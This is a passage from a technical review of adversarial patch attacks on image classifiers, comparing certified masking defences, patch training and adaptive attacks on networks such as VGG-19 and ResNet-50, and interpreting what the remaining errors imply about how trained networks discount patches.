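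The permitted changes are also far smaller than those of an adversarial patch. Each group contains four pixels, and $\varepsilon$ was 0.10 for the smaller network and 0.30 for the larger one. Turning four pixels from black to white is a change of $\sqrt{4}=2$, so the proofs cover changes only 5% to 15% as large. The proofs also cover only one wrong class per image, and none of the networks is convolutional, unlike those in the patch-training experiments.

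Masking defences can provide stronger guarantees for large networks. Saxena and colleagues certified 60.0% of traffic signs for a ResNet-50 with 23.6 million parameters, though the proof applies to the network together with PatchCleanser's masks. That combination was 85.7% accurate under attack, but the patches were optimized against the network alone, with 100 steps at one random position. Its accuracy against the best possible patch on these images therefore lies between 60.0% and 85.7%.

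Patch training alone gives no such lower limit. For Rao and colleagues' full-search CIFAR10 network, only the upper limit of 54.9% is known.

### What the remaining errors mean for the two accounts

The gap between old and new patches fits the discounting account well. Old patches made the ordinary VGG-19 predict the attacker's class on 91.0% of images, but the adversarially trained network did so on only 1.2%. If training had only spread out the evidence for the correct class, the old patches would still have added most of their false evidence, and the network would have needed a very large increase in correct evidence to outweigh it. Training must therefore have made the network respond less to those patches. A new search then found patches that the network discounts less effectively.

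If a network has only learned to discount familiar patterns, its robustness should disappear almost completely once the attacker adapts, as nearly happened with Lee and colleagues' detector. The classifiers kept more of their robustness. Under new patches covering 10% of the image, the adversarially trained VGG-19 was right ten times as often as the ordinary one. Wider use of the scene could explain part of this. Error on CIFAR10 rises during long attacks, which fits that explanation but fits equally well with a search that eventually finds unfamiliar patterns.

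Discounting is harder to evade when it targets the properties that make a patch effective. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) compares defences that detect or suppress patches and finds that adaptive attacks easily bypass some of them but not others. Two of the defences target unusually strong internal features and dense visual detail, and an attacker who avoids these properties also weakens the patch. By the same logic, a classifier that has learned to discount any region with extreme features should resist a new attack better than one that has learned to discount a particular texture.

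The network trained on a thousand stored patches may have learned such a general limit, since its accuracy stayed above 50% regardless of the starting pattern or attack settings. But the gradient attacks on it all used universal patches at random positions. Long attacks that fit both the patch and its position to each image caused most of the accuracy loss in the CIFAR10 networks, and Metzen and colleagues do not report a gradient attack of that kind on their network.
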